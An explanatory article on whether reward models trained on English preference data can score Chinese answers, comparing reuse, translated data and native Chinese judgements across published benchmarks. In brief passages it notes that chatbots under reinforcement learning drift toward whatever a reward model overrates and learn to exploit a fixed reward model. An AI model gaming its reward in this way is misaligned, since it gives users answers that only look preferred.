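# How well reward models trained on English preferences judge Chinese text

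## Reward models, preference pairs and what reuse across languages means

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to grade answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, meant to predict how much people would like that answer. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots to give answers people prefer. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

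Reward models learn to score text from preference judgements, most of which concern English text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that over 96% of the data OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was English. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier Chinese collections as mostly small or confined to particular domains. Anyone who wants a Chinese chatbot must therefore choose between reusing a reward model trained only on English judgements and paying for Chinese ones. An "English-trained" reward model is one whose preference data was all in English, whatever languages the underlying language model can process. Reuse is a serious option because many of these underlying models can process Chinese quite well.

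### From preference pairs to scores

Construction starts from a pretrained language model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Normally the network's last layer turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The builder takes that layer off and attaches a small linear layer with a single output. In the standard design, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the new layer works on the hidden state at the final token, the list of numbers that the network has computed once it has processed the prompt and the whole answer. In symbols,

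r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where x is the prompt, y the answer, h the hidden state, and w and b the weights of the new layer. Those weights typically start out random, so at first the score means nothing.

A reward model learns how to score answers by training on preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer the judge preferred. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) says the labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

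To learn from the pairs, the builder needs a rule that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. It makes the probability that a judge prefers one answer depend only on the gap between the two scores. Training then minimises the loss

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here y_w is the preferred answer (the winner), y_l is the rejected one, and E is the average over all pairs. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

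Suppose the model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69, and the loss on this pair is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. Each training step adjusts the weights to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and a pair's effect on the weights is proportional to one minus the predicted probability. The wrongly ordered pair therefore has more than twice the effect of the correctly ordered one (0.69 against 0.31).

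Only the gap between the two scores enters the loss, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same result. OpenAI's team had to set a zero point by hand before using its scores. A reward model could therefore score every Chinese answer five points too low and still rank every Chinese pair correctly. The error would do harm only where Chinese and English answers are compared on the same prompt, because the English answer would start five points ahead.

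The usual measure of a finished reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing gives 50%, so a useful model must score above that. A model that reliably ranked 40% of the pairs correctly and guessed on the rest would reach about 70%. Accuracy can fall below 50% if the model's scores tend to run opposite to the judges' preferences. High accuracy is also hard to interpret because people disagree about which answer is better. The labelers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Accuracy also depends only on which answer scores higher, so a gap of 0.01 counts the same as a gap of 5.

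### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. The chatbot's weights don't change.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, give the quantity to maximise as the average of

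r(x, y) − β(log π(y | x) − log π_SFT(y | x))

where π is the chatbot in training, π_SFT is the same chatbot before this stage, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The price is needed because a chatbot under this pressure will drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, including things no reader would like.

A reward model can also label data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) had a chatbot write four answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring as a pair. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces r(x, y) with a score computed from the chatbot's own probabilities, β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), which measures how much training has raised the answer's probability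 relative to a reference copy of the chatbot. The full score also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that this term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. The reward model isn't used after labelling, but its mistakes remain in the pairs.

Some developers skip the separate output layer and ask a language model which of two answers is better. The model, called a generative judge, replies in text. It can fill many of the same roles as a reward model with an output layer, but it works differently, so results for one may not hold for the other.

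### A Chinese prompt in an English-trained reward model

A user might ask, in Chinese, for a WeChat message asking their manager for a sick day. One answer is 王总您好,我今天发烧,想请假一天,急事请打我电话 ("Hello Director Wang, I have a fever today and would like a day off; please phone me if anything is urgent"). Another is 尊敬的王总:兹因本人身体不适,特申请病假一天,恳请批准为盼, which makes much the same request in the set phrases of an official letter. Most Chinese readers would probably choose the plainer message for a chat app.

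An English-trained reward model scores a pair of Chinese answers the same way it scores English ones. It splits the characters into tokens, computes a hidden state h at the end of each answer and multiplies h by w. Whether the better answer gets the higher score depends on how earlier training shaped h and w.

The reward models start from language models already trained on Chinese text. Hong and colleagues built on Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They report that the Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on more than 30 languages, and that 8% of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens behind the Llama 3 series were multilingual, or about 1.2 trillion tokens across all those languages. In such pretraining data, 兹因 and 为盼 very likely appeared in official letters and seldom in chat, and the model's hidden state may well reflect this. The model may also have learned from the English pairs that people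 mark down a message too stiff for its setting.

A reward model trained only on English preferences has no training pairs in which someone chose between two Chinese texts. It therefore has to extrapolate from English to judge how formal a Chinese employee should be with a manager, or when courtesy becomes officialese.

Zero-shot transfer means using a reward model in a language from which it saw no preference pairs in training. Wu and colleagues, who ran early transfer experiments, say the reward model must understand the new language, which pretraining on many languages is supposed to make possible. Quality must also carry over, so that a good English answer would still be good in translation. They consider this second assumption modest, but grant that people may judge answers differently across languages when a task depends on culture. In the sick-leave example, the model can probably parse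 the Chinese well enough, but English judgements of tone may not fit it.

The word "never" in the definition applies only to the pairs that the reward model itself learned from. Hong and colleagues started from the "Instruct" versions of Llama and Qwen, chat models that their makers had already tuned to answer users, and this earlier tuning may have included Chinese preferences. A reward model can therefore count as English-trained under the definition and still have learned some Chinese preferences from that tuning.

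### Three routes to a reward model for Chinese

Reuse is the cheapest route. It needs no Chinese preference data, and one English-trained model can serve any number of target languages.

A developer can instead machine-translate the English pairs into Chinese, keep the labels, and train a reward model on the result. Wu and colleagues call this "translate-train" and treat it as the obvious alternative to reuse. Hong and colleagues translated about 86,000 English pairs into Chinese and three other languages with the translation model X-ALMA. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses gpt-5-chat to translate 3,000 English pairs into each of five languages, including Chinese, but uses the translations to train a chatbot directly rather than to train a reward model.

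A reward model trained on translated data learns from Chinese text, but its preference labels were given to the English originals. If the translator garbles the preferred answer, or loses the difference that made it better, the label stays and is now wrong. Translated data is also likely to contain few of the faults that only a Chinese writer would commit. An English pair about a sick note, for example, would hardly be translated as 恳请批准为盼.

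Native Chinese preference data, meaning pairs written in Chinese and judged by Chinese-speaking people, avoids both problems but costs the most. Wu and colleagues add that developers should ideally collect new judgements from time to time, since a chatbot learns to exploit a fixed reward model. In practice, people often label only the smaller share of the data. Wen and colleagues had people label a core set and GPT-4o label a much larger one, then filtered GPT-4o's labels with a reward model trained on the core set. English data also includes machine labels. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 60,000 of the roughly 108,000 pairs from which Hong and colleagues drew their training set.

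Comparing reuse with translation is close to a controlled experiment, because the pairs and labels are the same and only the language of the text differs, apart from any errors introduced in translation. When reuse is compared with native data, the prompts, answers, judges and usually the number of pairs differ as well as the language, so any of these could explain better results from native data.

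### Translated and native test sets

Most of the tests descend from *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), an English benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in four categories. Chat (358 pairs) sets thorough, correct answers against clearly weaker ones. Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and answers that look good but respond to a slightly different instruction. Safety (740) rewards refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that contain alarming words. Reasoning (1,431) has 447 mathematics problems and 984 programming tasks in which the worse answer has a bug. The four categories count equally in the overall average, so one Chat pair weighs about four times as much as one Reasoning pair. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, followed in June 2025, but the Chinese versions in the transfer studies derive from the original.

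A translated test set is an English benchmark of this kind put into Chinese. In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to produce such sets in 23 languages, and *CroCo* (2026) still uses the result to vet its reward models. Every Chinese item has an English counterpart, so if a reward model gets the English pair right and the Chinese pair wrong, the difficulty of the question cannot be the reason. The translation can be, because a clumsy rendering may spoil the better answer and make it look as if the reward model failed.

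Translation also narrows what the test covers. Gureja and colleagues removed prompts that make sense only in English, such as a request for two rhymes for "moon", along with some coding prompts that translate badly, and did not replace them with uniquely Chinese ones. Chat lost 62 pairs and Chat Hard lost 49, while Safety lost 4 and Reasoning lost 1. Native speakers checked samples of the labels in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, but not in Chinese, and the benchmark is not designed to test cultural preferences. High accuracy on it means that the model's English judgments hold up in Chinese translation, but doesn't establish that the model agrees with Chinese readers.

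To measure how well a reward model agrees with Chinese readers, researchers need a native test set, in which the prompts and answers are written in Chinese and people judge them in Chinese. The main example is CheemsBench, by Wen and colleagues. The sick-leave pair could appear in such a set, but a native set has no matching English version. If a reward model scores 90% on RewardBench and 75% on a native Chinese set, the 15-point gap may be due to the language, but the Chinese prompts may also be harder, the answers closer in quality or the judges less consistent. Narrowing down the cause requires testing a second reward model, trained on Chinese judgements, on the same Chinese set.

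## The case for reusing English-trained reward models in Chinese

People who favour reuse think most of what makes an answer good has little to do with its language. A proof with a wrong step is wrong in Chinese too, and a summary that leaves out the main event of an article is poor in any language. On this view, English preference pairs already contain most of what a judge of Chinese answers has to learn, and the reward model only needs to process both languages.

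Wu and colleagues, who made this argument in 2024, also had a precedent for it. Researchers had fine-tuned multilingual models on English tasks for years, and the models could often then do the same tasks in other languages.

### What the argument assumes

Reusing an English-trained reward model in Chinese requires only that, given two translated answers, Chinese readers prefer the same one English readers preferred in the original. They don't have to like it as much. *CroCo* relies on this when labelling pairs for DPO, although in practice the scores hardly shifted between languages. When an English-trained reward model scored one chatbot's answers in seven European languages, the averages differed by at most about 0.9 points between languages, while the standard deviation within each language was about 6.

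Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, turn the argument into an inequality. They define a reward model's error ε as the average of σ(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)), which is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the worse answer. For English and Chinese, their theorem becomes

ε_Chinese ≤ ε_English + (K/2) · W

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the English and Chinese data, roughly the least shifting needed to turn one into the other. K limits how fast the score can change with the input. If the base model gives a Chinese answer and its English original nearly the same hidden state, W measured on those states is small, and the reward model can't do much worse in Chinese than in English. But the theorem uses a single true reward function for both languages, so it assumes that the better answer in English is also the better one in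 Chinese.

Wu and colleagues expect transfer to be worse on tasks that depend on culture, but they did not measure how much worse.

Reusing English-trained reward models is also practical, because English preference data is plentiful and most other languages have little. Wu and colleagues got 22,076 English training pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats with human rankings, along with 13,714 in Spanish and only 2,627 in Russian. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 earlier reward models and generative judges, 13 of which were trained on a single language.

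A developer who doubts that the reward model can handle Chinese can also translate the answers into English and score the translations. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) describes this variant, which lets the reward model score text in the language it was trained on. The score then depends on what the translation preserves. For example, 恳请批准为盼 might be translated as "I hope you will approve", which loses the stiffness that makes the phrase wrong for WeChat.

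### The first transfer experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on summarisation and dialogue. For summarisation they used Seahorse, a collection of documents and human-rated summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They trained one reward model per language, starting from mT5-XL, a multilingual Google model with 3.7 billion parameters. The training data were single summaries labelled "good" or "bad", not preference pairs. For dialogue they used the OpenAssistant pairs and a small Google model, PaLM-2-XXS.

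They then used each reward model to improve outputs in its own language and in the others, using best-of-n with n set to 64. For summaries, they also reported results from reinforcement learning, which worked poorly on the dialogue data. A judge compared each result with an output from the same chatbot without a reward model, so a win rate above 50% means that the reward model helped. Two large language models, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, judged outputs in all the languages. Humans judged only English and Spanish outputs, with 100 comparisons for each combination of languages under best-of-n and 250 under reinforcement learning.

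English worked well as a source language. The table gives win rates for best-of-64 summaries, judged by PaLM-2-L. The middle column is for reward models trained on the English ratings after Google Translate had translated the texts into the target language.

| Language of the summaries | English-trained | Trained on translated English data | Trained on human ratings in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
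| German | 56.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 |
| Spanish | 66.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| Russian | 70.7 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| Turkish | 67.2 | 64.5 | 60.4 |
| Vietnamese | 63.1 | 53.1 | 58.0 |
| Average | 64.7 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

The English-trained reward model came first in all five languages, ahead even of models trained on human ratings in the language itself. This result counts against the view that each language needs its own judgements. The English-trained model may have done better partly because it had more data, since Seahorse has 14,031 English training ratings and between 7,679 and 8,741 in each of the other languages.

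The results also depend on the judge and the method. With GPT-4 as the judge and reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, the English-trained model averaged 58.4 over the same five languages and the own-language models averaged 58.5. Human judges of Spanish summaries slightly favoured the Spanish-trained model under best-of-n (69.0 against 67.4) and the English-trained one under reinforcement learning (65.9 against 62.7), but there were too few comparisons for either difference to mean much.

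The ranking changes when the reward models are tested on held-out human ratings of summaries. The own-language models agreed with the raters 70.7% of the time on average, compared with 66.7% for the English-trained model, which was ahead only in Russian. Yet the English-trained model's choices won more often when PaLM-2-L was the judge. Wu and colleagues suspect that a chatbot can more easily exploit the quirks of a reward model trained in its own language. Whatever the reason, a good win rate doesn't show that a reward model has learned the preferences of the people who speak the language.

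The paper's best-known result is that, according to its abstract, people preferred outputs produced with a reward model from another language in more than 70% of cases at best. The exact figure is 71.4%, from a Spanish-trained reward model choosing English dialogue. The reverse case is the one that matters for reusing English-trained models, and people preferred an English-trained model's choices of Spanish dialogue 52.0% of the time. The Spanish-trained model reached only 56.4% on Spanish dialogue, so the task was hard for both.

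Across all 30 combinations of two different languages, direct transfer averaged 58.8 and training on translated data 57.5. Direct transfer's six-point lead with English as the source, shown in the table, accounts for about three-quarters of that difference. With Russian as the source, translation did better (56.0 against 53.8). Wu and colleagues' data therefore support reusing English reward models over translating English data, but they provide much weaker support for reuse in general.

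The six languages tested did not include Chinese. Only Russian used a non-Latin script, and none used Chinese characters. Wu and colleagues checked whether grammatical features, frequency in the pretraining data and other properties predicted which languages transfer well to which, and found none that did. Six languages are too few to rule out an effect of the distance between English and Chinese, though the finding might ease that concern somewhat.

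### A controlled test in Chinese

In a study released in October 2024 and published in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, Hong and colleagues used X-ALMA to translate English preference pairs into Chinese, Spanish, Italian and Korean. The pairs came from five collections. SafeRLHF and WildGuard concern harmful requests, HelpSteer2 concerns helpfulness, and OffsetBias aims to correct common biases in automatic judges. Magpie, the largest, consists of synthetic prompts with answers by language models. The team trained separate reward models on the English data and on each translation, starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and again from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. An appendix adds the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

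They also translated RewardBench into the four languages. On the Chinese version the average accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Language of the training pairs | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.2 | 72.2 | 70.7 |
| Spanish | 68.8 | 70.4 | 73.2 |
| Italian | 68.8 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| Korean | 67.9 | 68.4 | 72.1 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 69.4 | 69.6 |

With all three base models, training on English preference pairs gave higher accuracy on Chinese text than training on Chinese translations of the same pairs. The difference was 4.6 points with Llama, 2.8 with the smaller Qwen and 1.1 with the larger Qwen (7B). Judging by the number of items in RewardBench, each of these averages has a standard error of about one point from sampling alone. The Llama result is hard to attribute to chance, but the 7B result could easily be noise. The averages also combine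 a large advantage for English training on reasoning with a large disadvantage on ordinary chat.

Reward models trained on translated Chinese pairs, shown in the bottom row, judged Chinese text no better than those trained on other languages. They have the lowest score for two of the base models and the second lowest for the other. Spanish and Italian pairs gave better results than Chinese pairs for every base model, though they have no more to do with Chinese than English pairs do. The test items are also translations from English, which if anything should have favoured the models trained on translated Chinese. A reward model therefore doesn't need to have seen Chinese pairs to judge text of this kind, which is the central claim of the case for reuse.

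Hong and colleagues call English a *lingua franca* for reward models, meaning that it is the best language to train them in. They attribute its lead to how little English training changes the base model's hidden states. The 3B results fit the claim, but at 7B English comes fourth of five on Chinese text, 2.5 points behind Spanish and 1.4 behind Korean.

Translation quality can't explain that result, because the Spanish and Korean pairs were translated with X-ALMA and the English ones weren't. The Spanish-trained 7B model wasn't better in every language either. It scored 87.5% on the original English RewardBench, against 89.9% for the English-trained model, and was narrowly behind on the Korean version (73.0% against 73.3%). It was narrowly ahead on the Spanish (81.0% against 80.1%) and Italian (80.7% against 80.0%) versions. The margins are small, and Hong and colleagues give one score per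 model, with no measure of how much a second training run might differ. Still, if English were the best source in general, using a larger model from the same family should not have reversed the order.

Other studies also found that the best source language varies. When Wu and colleagues trained models to summarize using reinforcement learning, with GPT-4 as the judge, the Vietnamese-trained reward model beat the English-trained one in all four other languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studies training on reasoning tasks, without a preference-trained reward model. English was often not the best source there either, and training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese for two Qwen3 models.

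These results give developers little reason to translate English pairs into Spanish before scoring Chinese answers. A lead of 2.5 points with one base model might not recur with the next, and English pairs are ready to use. English works about as well as the alternatives tested so far, though the results don't show that it has any special advantage.

### What "Chinese" meant in the test

The Chinese model in this experiment, which Hong and colleagues call the "target language" reward model, learned from translated pairs that kept their English labels. No Chinese speaker chose between two Chinese answers in building the data, so the result does not show that English judgements work better than Chinese ones.

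The experiment compares two ways of using the same English judgements. A developer who already owns 86,000 English pairs can conclude from it that translating them into Chinese is probably wasted effort. It doesn't test whether 86,000 pairs by Chinese writers, judged by Chinese readers, would give a better reward model, and a translated RewardBench could hardly settle that question.

Wu and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison because they trained their own-language reward models on human ratings of summaries in that language. Those models were more accurate than the English-trained one in four of five languages. The results don't show whether the difference in Chinese would be large, as in German (almost nine points), or small, as in Vietnamese (half a point).

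### A second test with the opposite result

Wu and Choudhury ran a similar comparison in January 2025 and found that translation helped. They took questions from three Reddit forums, each with pairs of more and less preferred answers, and used the NLLB model to translate them into Korean, Thai and Chinese. They trained one reward model on the English pairs and another on the translated pairs, both starting from Google's Gemma-2B. They tested both on 1,000 translated pairs per forum and averaged the results over three training runs.

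On Chinese legal questions, the English-trained model scored 61% and the translated-data model 67%. On science questions, they scored 59% and 62%. Both scored 68% on questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. The translated-data model also won all six comparisons in Korean and Thai. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the legal result is fairly solid and the science result less so, but the translated-data model never scored lower.

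Several differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. Gemma-2B is smaller than the Llama and Qwen models and probably less multilingual, and the argument for reuse depends on a base model that already handles Chinese well. The training and test questions also came from the same forums, so the translated-data model was trained on the same vocabulary it was tested on. Wu and Choudhury suggest that specialised terms are harder to transfer across languages, which would fit the larger gap in law. Reddit questions also contain little mathematics or code, where Hong and colleagues' English-trained models had their biggest advantage. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters.

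The same study describes a way to improve transfer without Chinese labels. Wu and Choudhury add a second output to the reward model, called a critic, which learns to tell English from Chinese by the hidden states. They train the base model to make the two languages hard for the critic to tell apart, while the usual output keeps learning from English preferences. This reduces W in the inequality above. Accuracy in Chinese was 68%, 62% and 67% on the three forums, about the same as with translated and labelled pairs. The method still needs Chinese text, and this experiment used translated Reddit posts with the labels removed.

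This result partly supports reuse, since English labels were enough once the model had adapted to Chinese text. It also shows that an English-trained reward model can lose accuracy without that adaptation, which takes fairly few resources. Training on the English and translated pairs together did better still, with 70%, 64% and 69%. Translation may therefore work better alongside the English data than in place of it, although Wu and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from combining English and German ratings.

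### Reuse with newer models

In May 2026, *CroCo* treated transfer from English as established, citing work by Wu, Hong and their colleagues. It uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model built on a multilingual base and trained only on English preferences. That model averages 88.2% across the 23 languages of M-RewardBench, the translated benchmark by Gureja and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo, a generative judge from the first round of tests, scored 83.5%.

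English-trained reward models have clearly improved since 2024, but this average is weak evidence about Chinese in particular. *CroCo* reports separate scores for only six languages, all European and all scoring above 90%, so some of the other 17 must fall below the average. The chatbots later trained in the study also wrote only European languages in Latin script, and *CroCo* lists other scripts among the open questions.

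*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) went back to collecting human judgements, and presents a large set of annotated pairs with a multilingual part. A reward model trained only on that part scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, an English test, while one trained on the English parts scored 79.9%. On JudgeBench, another English test, the English-trained model had the highest score, 73.7%. Preferences can evidently carry over into English as well as out of it, as one would expect if quality depends little on language. The result also suggests that Hong and colleagues' non-English pairs may have done poorly at 3B more because of machine translation than because of the languages themselves.

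Anugraha and colleagues trained generative judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages and found that the multilingual training made the judges more robust in those languages. The judges still did best when their instructions and written reasoning were in English, even if the answers they compared were in another language.

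## The case for collecting Chinese preference judgements

The case for new Chinese data starts from what the translated tests left out, which is the choices of Chinese readers.

Wen and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, made this case in detail in 2025. They object that researchers build and test reward models mostly in English, and that language models, rather than people, label much of the training data. As a result, they argue, existing reward models predict Chinese users' preferences poorly. They want people to judge Chinese answers, both to test reward models and to train them.

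The two complaints are separate, because a dataset in either language can have human or machine labels. If the problem is machine labels rather than language, better English data might serve Chinese users nearly as well as Chinese data would.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading English-trained reward model, scored 91.1% on the Chinese part of M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark, but 74.9% on the Chinese part of CARB, a test of cultural awareness. That is a drop of about 16 points, compared with 22 in Arabic and 13 in Japanese. CARB may also be harder for reasons unrelated to culture, so cultural differences may not explain the whole drop in Chinese.

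### How CheemsBench works

CheemsBench starts with 2,492 Chinese prompts. Wen and colleagues took 1,146 from public datasets, including GAOKAO-Bench, which uses questions from China's university entrance exam, and HalluQA, which tests whether chatbots make things up in Chinese. Most of the other 1,346 come from people using real products, and the rest are public prompts that GPT reworked and people checked.

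Chatbots then wrote five answers to each prompt. The chatbots included Chinese models such as Qwen2 and GLM-4 and American ones such as Llama 3.1, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some answers, especially from Llama models, switched to other languages or became gibberish. Annotators removed the badly garbled ones but kept those with an occasional foreign word, since reward models have to score such answers too.

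Next, annotators compared the answers three at a time, in five tasks per prompt. If the answers A to E are arranged in a circle, each task covers three neighbours: ABC, BCD, CDE, DEA and EAB. Together the tasks cover all ten possible pairs, five of them twice. The tasks went to different annotators, who worked independently.

Independent judgements can contradict one another. One annotator may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. An algorithm finds such cycles and merges the answers in each into a tie, on the assumption that they are about equally good. It repeats this until no cycles remain, then ranks the answers.

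Suppose annotators' preferences among answers A, B and C form a cycle, and they put D above all three and E below them. The ranking is then D first, A, B and C tied, and E last. Tied pairs don't count, which leaves seven usable pairs out of ten. The benchmark also averages seven usable pairs per prompt, for a total of 17,600. Leaving out ties probably makes the test easier, because the answers that people find hardest to rank are the most likely to end up tied.

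Reward models get two scores, pairwise accuracy and exact match. Exact match is the share of prompts for which the model orders every usable pair correctly, so it is much stricter. A model with 75% pairwise accuracy whose errors fell at random would get seven pairs in a row right only about 13% of the time. In practice, errors cluster on certain prompts, and the best public models score about 30% on exact match.

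The judges were 29 professional annotators with bachelor's degrees, who could look up facts. Two of them labelled each prompt separately and had to reach 90% agreement. They settled disputes using written guidelines rather than personal judgement, and referred the hardest cases to other teams. Even so, about a fifth of the human judgements conflicted with the final rankings. When GPT-4o labelled the same material, its conflict rate was 26% on the public prompts and 32% on the user prompts.

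This procedure makes the labels more consistent, but it also means that CheemsBench records how trained graders apply one team's standards. Ordinary users might choose differently. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may have introduced biases and that the data may miss regional differences among Chinese speakers.

### CheemsRM against the English-trained models

The team also trained its own reward model, CheemsRM, on a new Chinese dataset called CheemsPreference. The table compares CheemsRM with some of the public models the team tested. All figures are percentages.

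| Reward model | RewardBench (English) | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, user prompts | Exact match, public prompts | Exact match, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 32.9 | 31.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.1 | 73.5 | 32.1 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 94.1 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 31.7 | 27.1 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 71.5 | 67.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
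| CheemsRM | 91.9 | 85.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 | 43.1 |

Skywork v0.2 had the highest English score of any model in the study but misjudged about a quarter of the Chinese pairs. CheemsBench may be harder than RewardBench, but on the same Chinese pairs, CheemsRM was 10.6 points more accurate than Skywork v0.2 for public prompts and 9.7 points more accurate for user prompts. This suggests that a reward model can get many of these pairs right with suitable training.

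Reward models from Chinese developers do not necessarily score higher than English-trained ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory's internlm2-20b-reward scored 71.4% on public prompts and 65.2% on user prompts, below the leading English-trained models on both.

CheemsRM was built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a Chinese-made model with 72 billion parameters, while Skywork was built on Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion. CheemsRM's lead could therefore come partly from its base model. Separating the effect of the base model from that of the preference data requires training the same base model on different data.

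### English and Chinese data on one base model

Wen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on each of 13 existing preference datasets and tested the resulting reward models on CheemsBench. The table gives the accuracy of seven of these models.

| Training data | Language | Public prompts | User prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | English | 76.8 | 74.8 |
| Skywork | English | 75.7 | 74.9 |
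| HH-RLHF | English | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| Huozi | Chinese | 72.8 | 68.2 |
| Kyara | Chinese | 70.5 | 66.4 |
| HH-RLHF-cn | Chinese | 70.4 | 64.6 |
| Zhihu | Chinese | 46.3 | 48.7 |

The base model explains little of CheemsRM's lead. Qwen trained on the Skywork data was almost exactly as accurate as the public Skywork model, which is built on the much smaller Gemma. CheemsRM, also built on Qwen, scored more than eight points higher than the best Qwen model trained on an English dataset.

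But the older Chinese datasets did worse than the English ones. UltraFeedback beat Huozi, the best of the four Chinese datasets, by 4.0 points on public prompts and 6.6 on user prompts. Sampling error is roughly one point, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, although each figure comes from a single training run. A developer choosing among these datasets to build a Chinese reward model would have done better with English data, as the other camp would expect.

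Wen and colleagues conclude that Chinese needs better preference data, and the table is also consistent with that conclusion. Some of the Chinese sets were small. *COIG-P* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper on another Chinese dataset, lists 64,000 pairs for UltraFeedback, but 16,000 for Huozi and 3,000 for Zhihu. The reward model trained on Zhihu did worse than guessing. Size does not fully explain the results, though, since HH-RLHF-cn has 344,000 pairs and still did worse than Huozi. English data could also give poor results. Training on MathPreference, an English set not shown in the table, led to scores of 56.6% and 50.2%.

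The results for HH-RLHF-cn are hard to interpret because the dataset's origin is unclear. Its name suggests a Chinese version of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the American company Anthropic with human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, but Wen and colleagues give no source for it. *COIG-P* traces a dataset of nearly the same name to a collection on Hugging Face and mentions it among attempts to label Chinese data with language models.

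If HH-RLHF-cn is mostly a translation, we can learn little from it about native Chinese judgements. It would support Hong and colleagues' finding that English pairs work better than their Chinese translations. The English original was ahead by 4.9 points on public prompts and 9.4 on user prompts, a bigger gap than any Hong and colleagues found.

The table also gives little support to the complaint about machine labels. A language model scored the answers in UltraFeedback and people labelled HH-RLHF, yet UltraFeedback did at least as well. This is only a rough check because the two datasets differ in many other ways, but CheemsPreference allows a closer comparison.

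### Human and machine labels for Chinese answers

For CheemsPreference, people ranked the answers to 3,260 prompts using the same procedure as for CheemsBench. GPT-4o compared every pair of answers to 27,861 prompts, with the order shuffled each time. The answers came from mostly the same chatbots as for CheemsBench, plus some newer ones.

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on each part and on several filtered versions of GPT-4o's labels.

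| Training data | Public prompts | User prompts | RewardBench (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 85.2 | 82.3 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o labels, unfiltered | 77.8 | 74.3 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o labels, balanced for length | 79.0 | 76.8 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered by a human-trained reward model | 83.7 | 82.1 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o labels, both treatments | 83.7 | 82.6 | 91.7 |
| Human labels plus treated GPT-4o labels | 85.7 | 83.2 | 91.9 |

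The human labels led to much higher accuracy with about a ninth as many pairs. GPT-4o's unfiltered labels for Chinese answers to Chinese prompts did about as well as UltraFeedback, so Chinese text gave no clear advantage over English text when both had machine labels. Most of CheemsRM's lead over models trained on English data must therefore come from the human judgements.

Answer length explains part of the difference. The answers GPT-4o preferred averaged 458 characters and those it rejected averaged 394, so training on its labels pushes a reward model towards longer text. In the human-labelled part the averages were 440 and 433, and in CheemsBench the preferred answers were slightly shorter than the rejected ones. Balancing GPT-4o's data so that the longer answer was preferred half the time raised accuracy by 1.2 and 2.5 points. Length bias is not specific to Chinese, and careful English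 labelling could also correct it.

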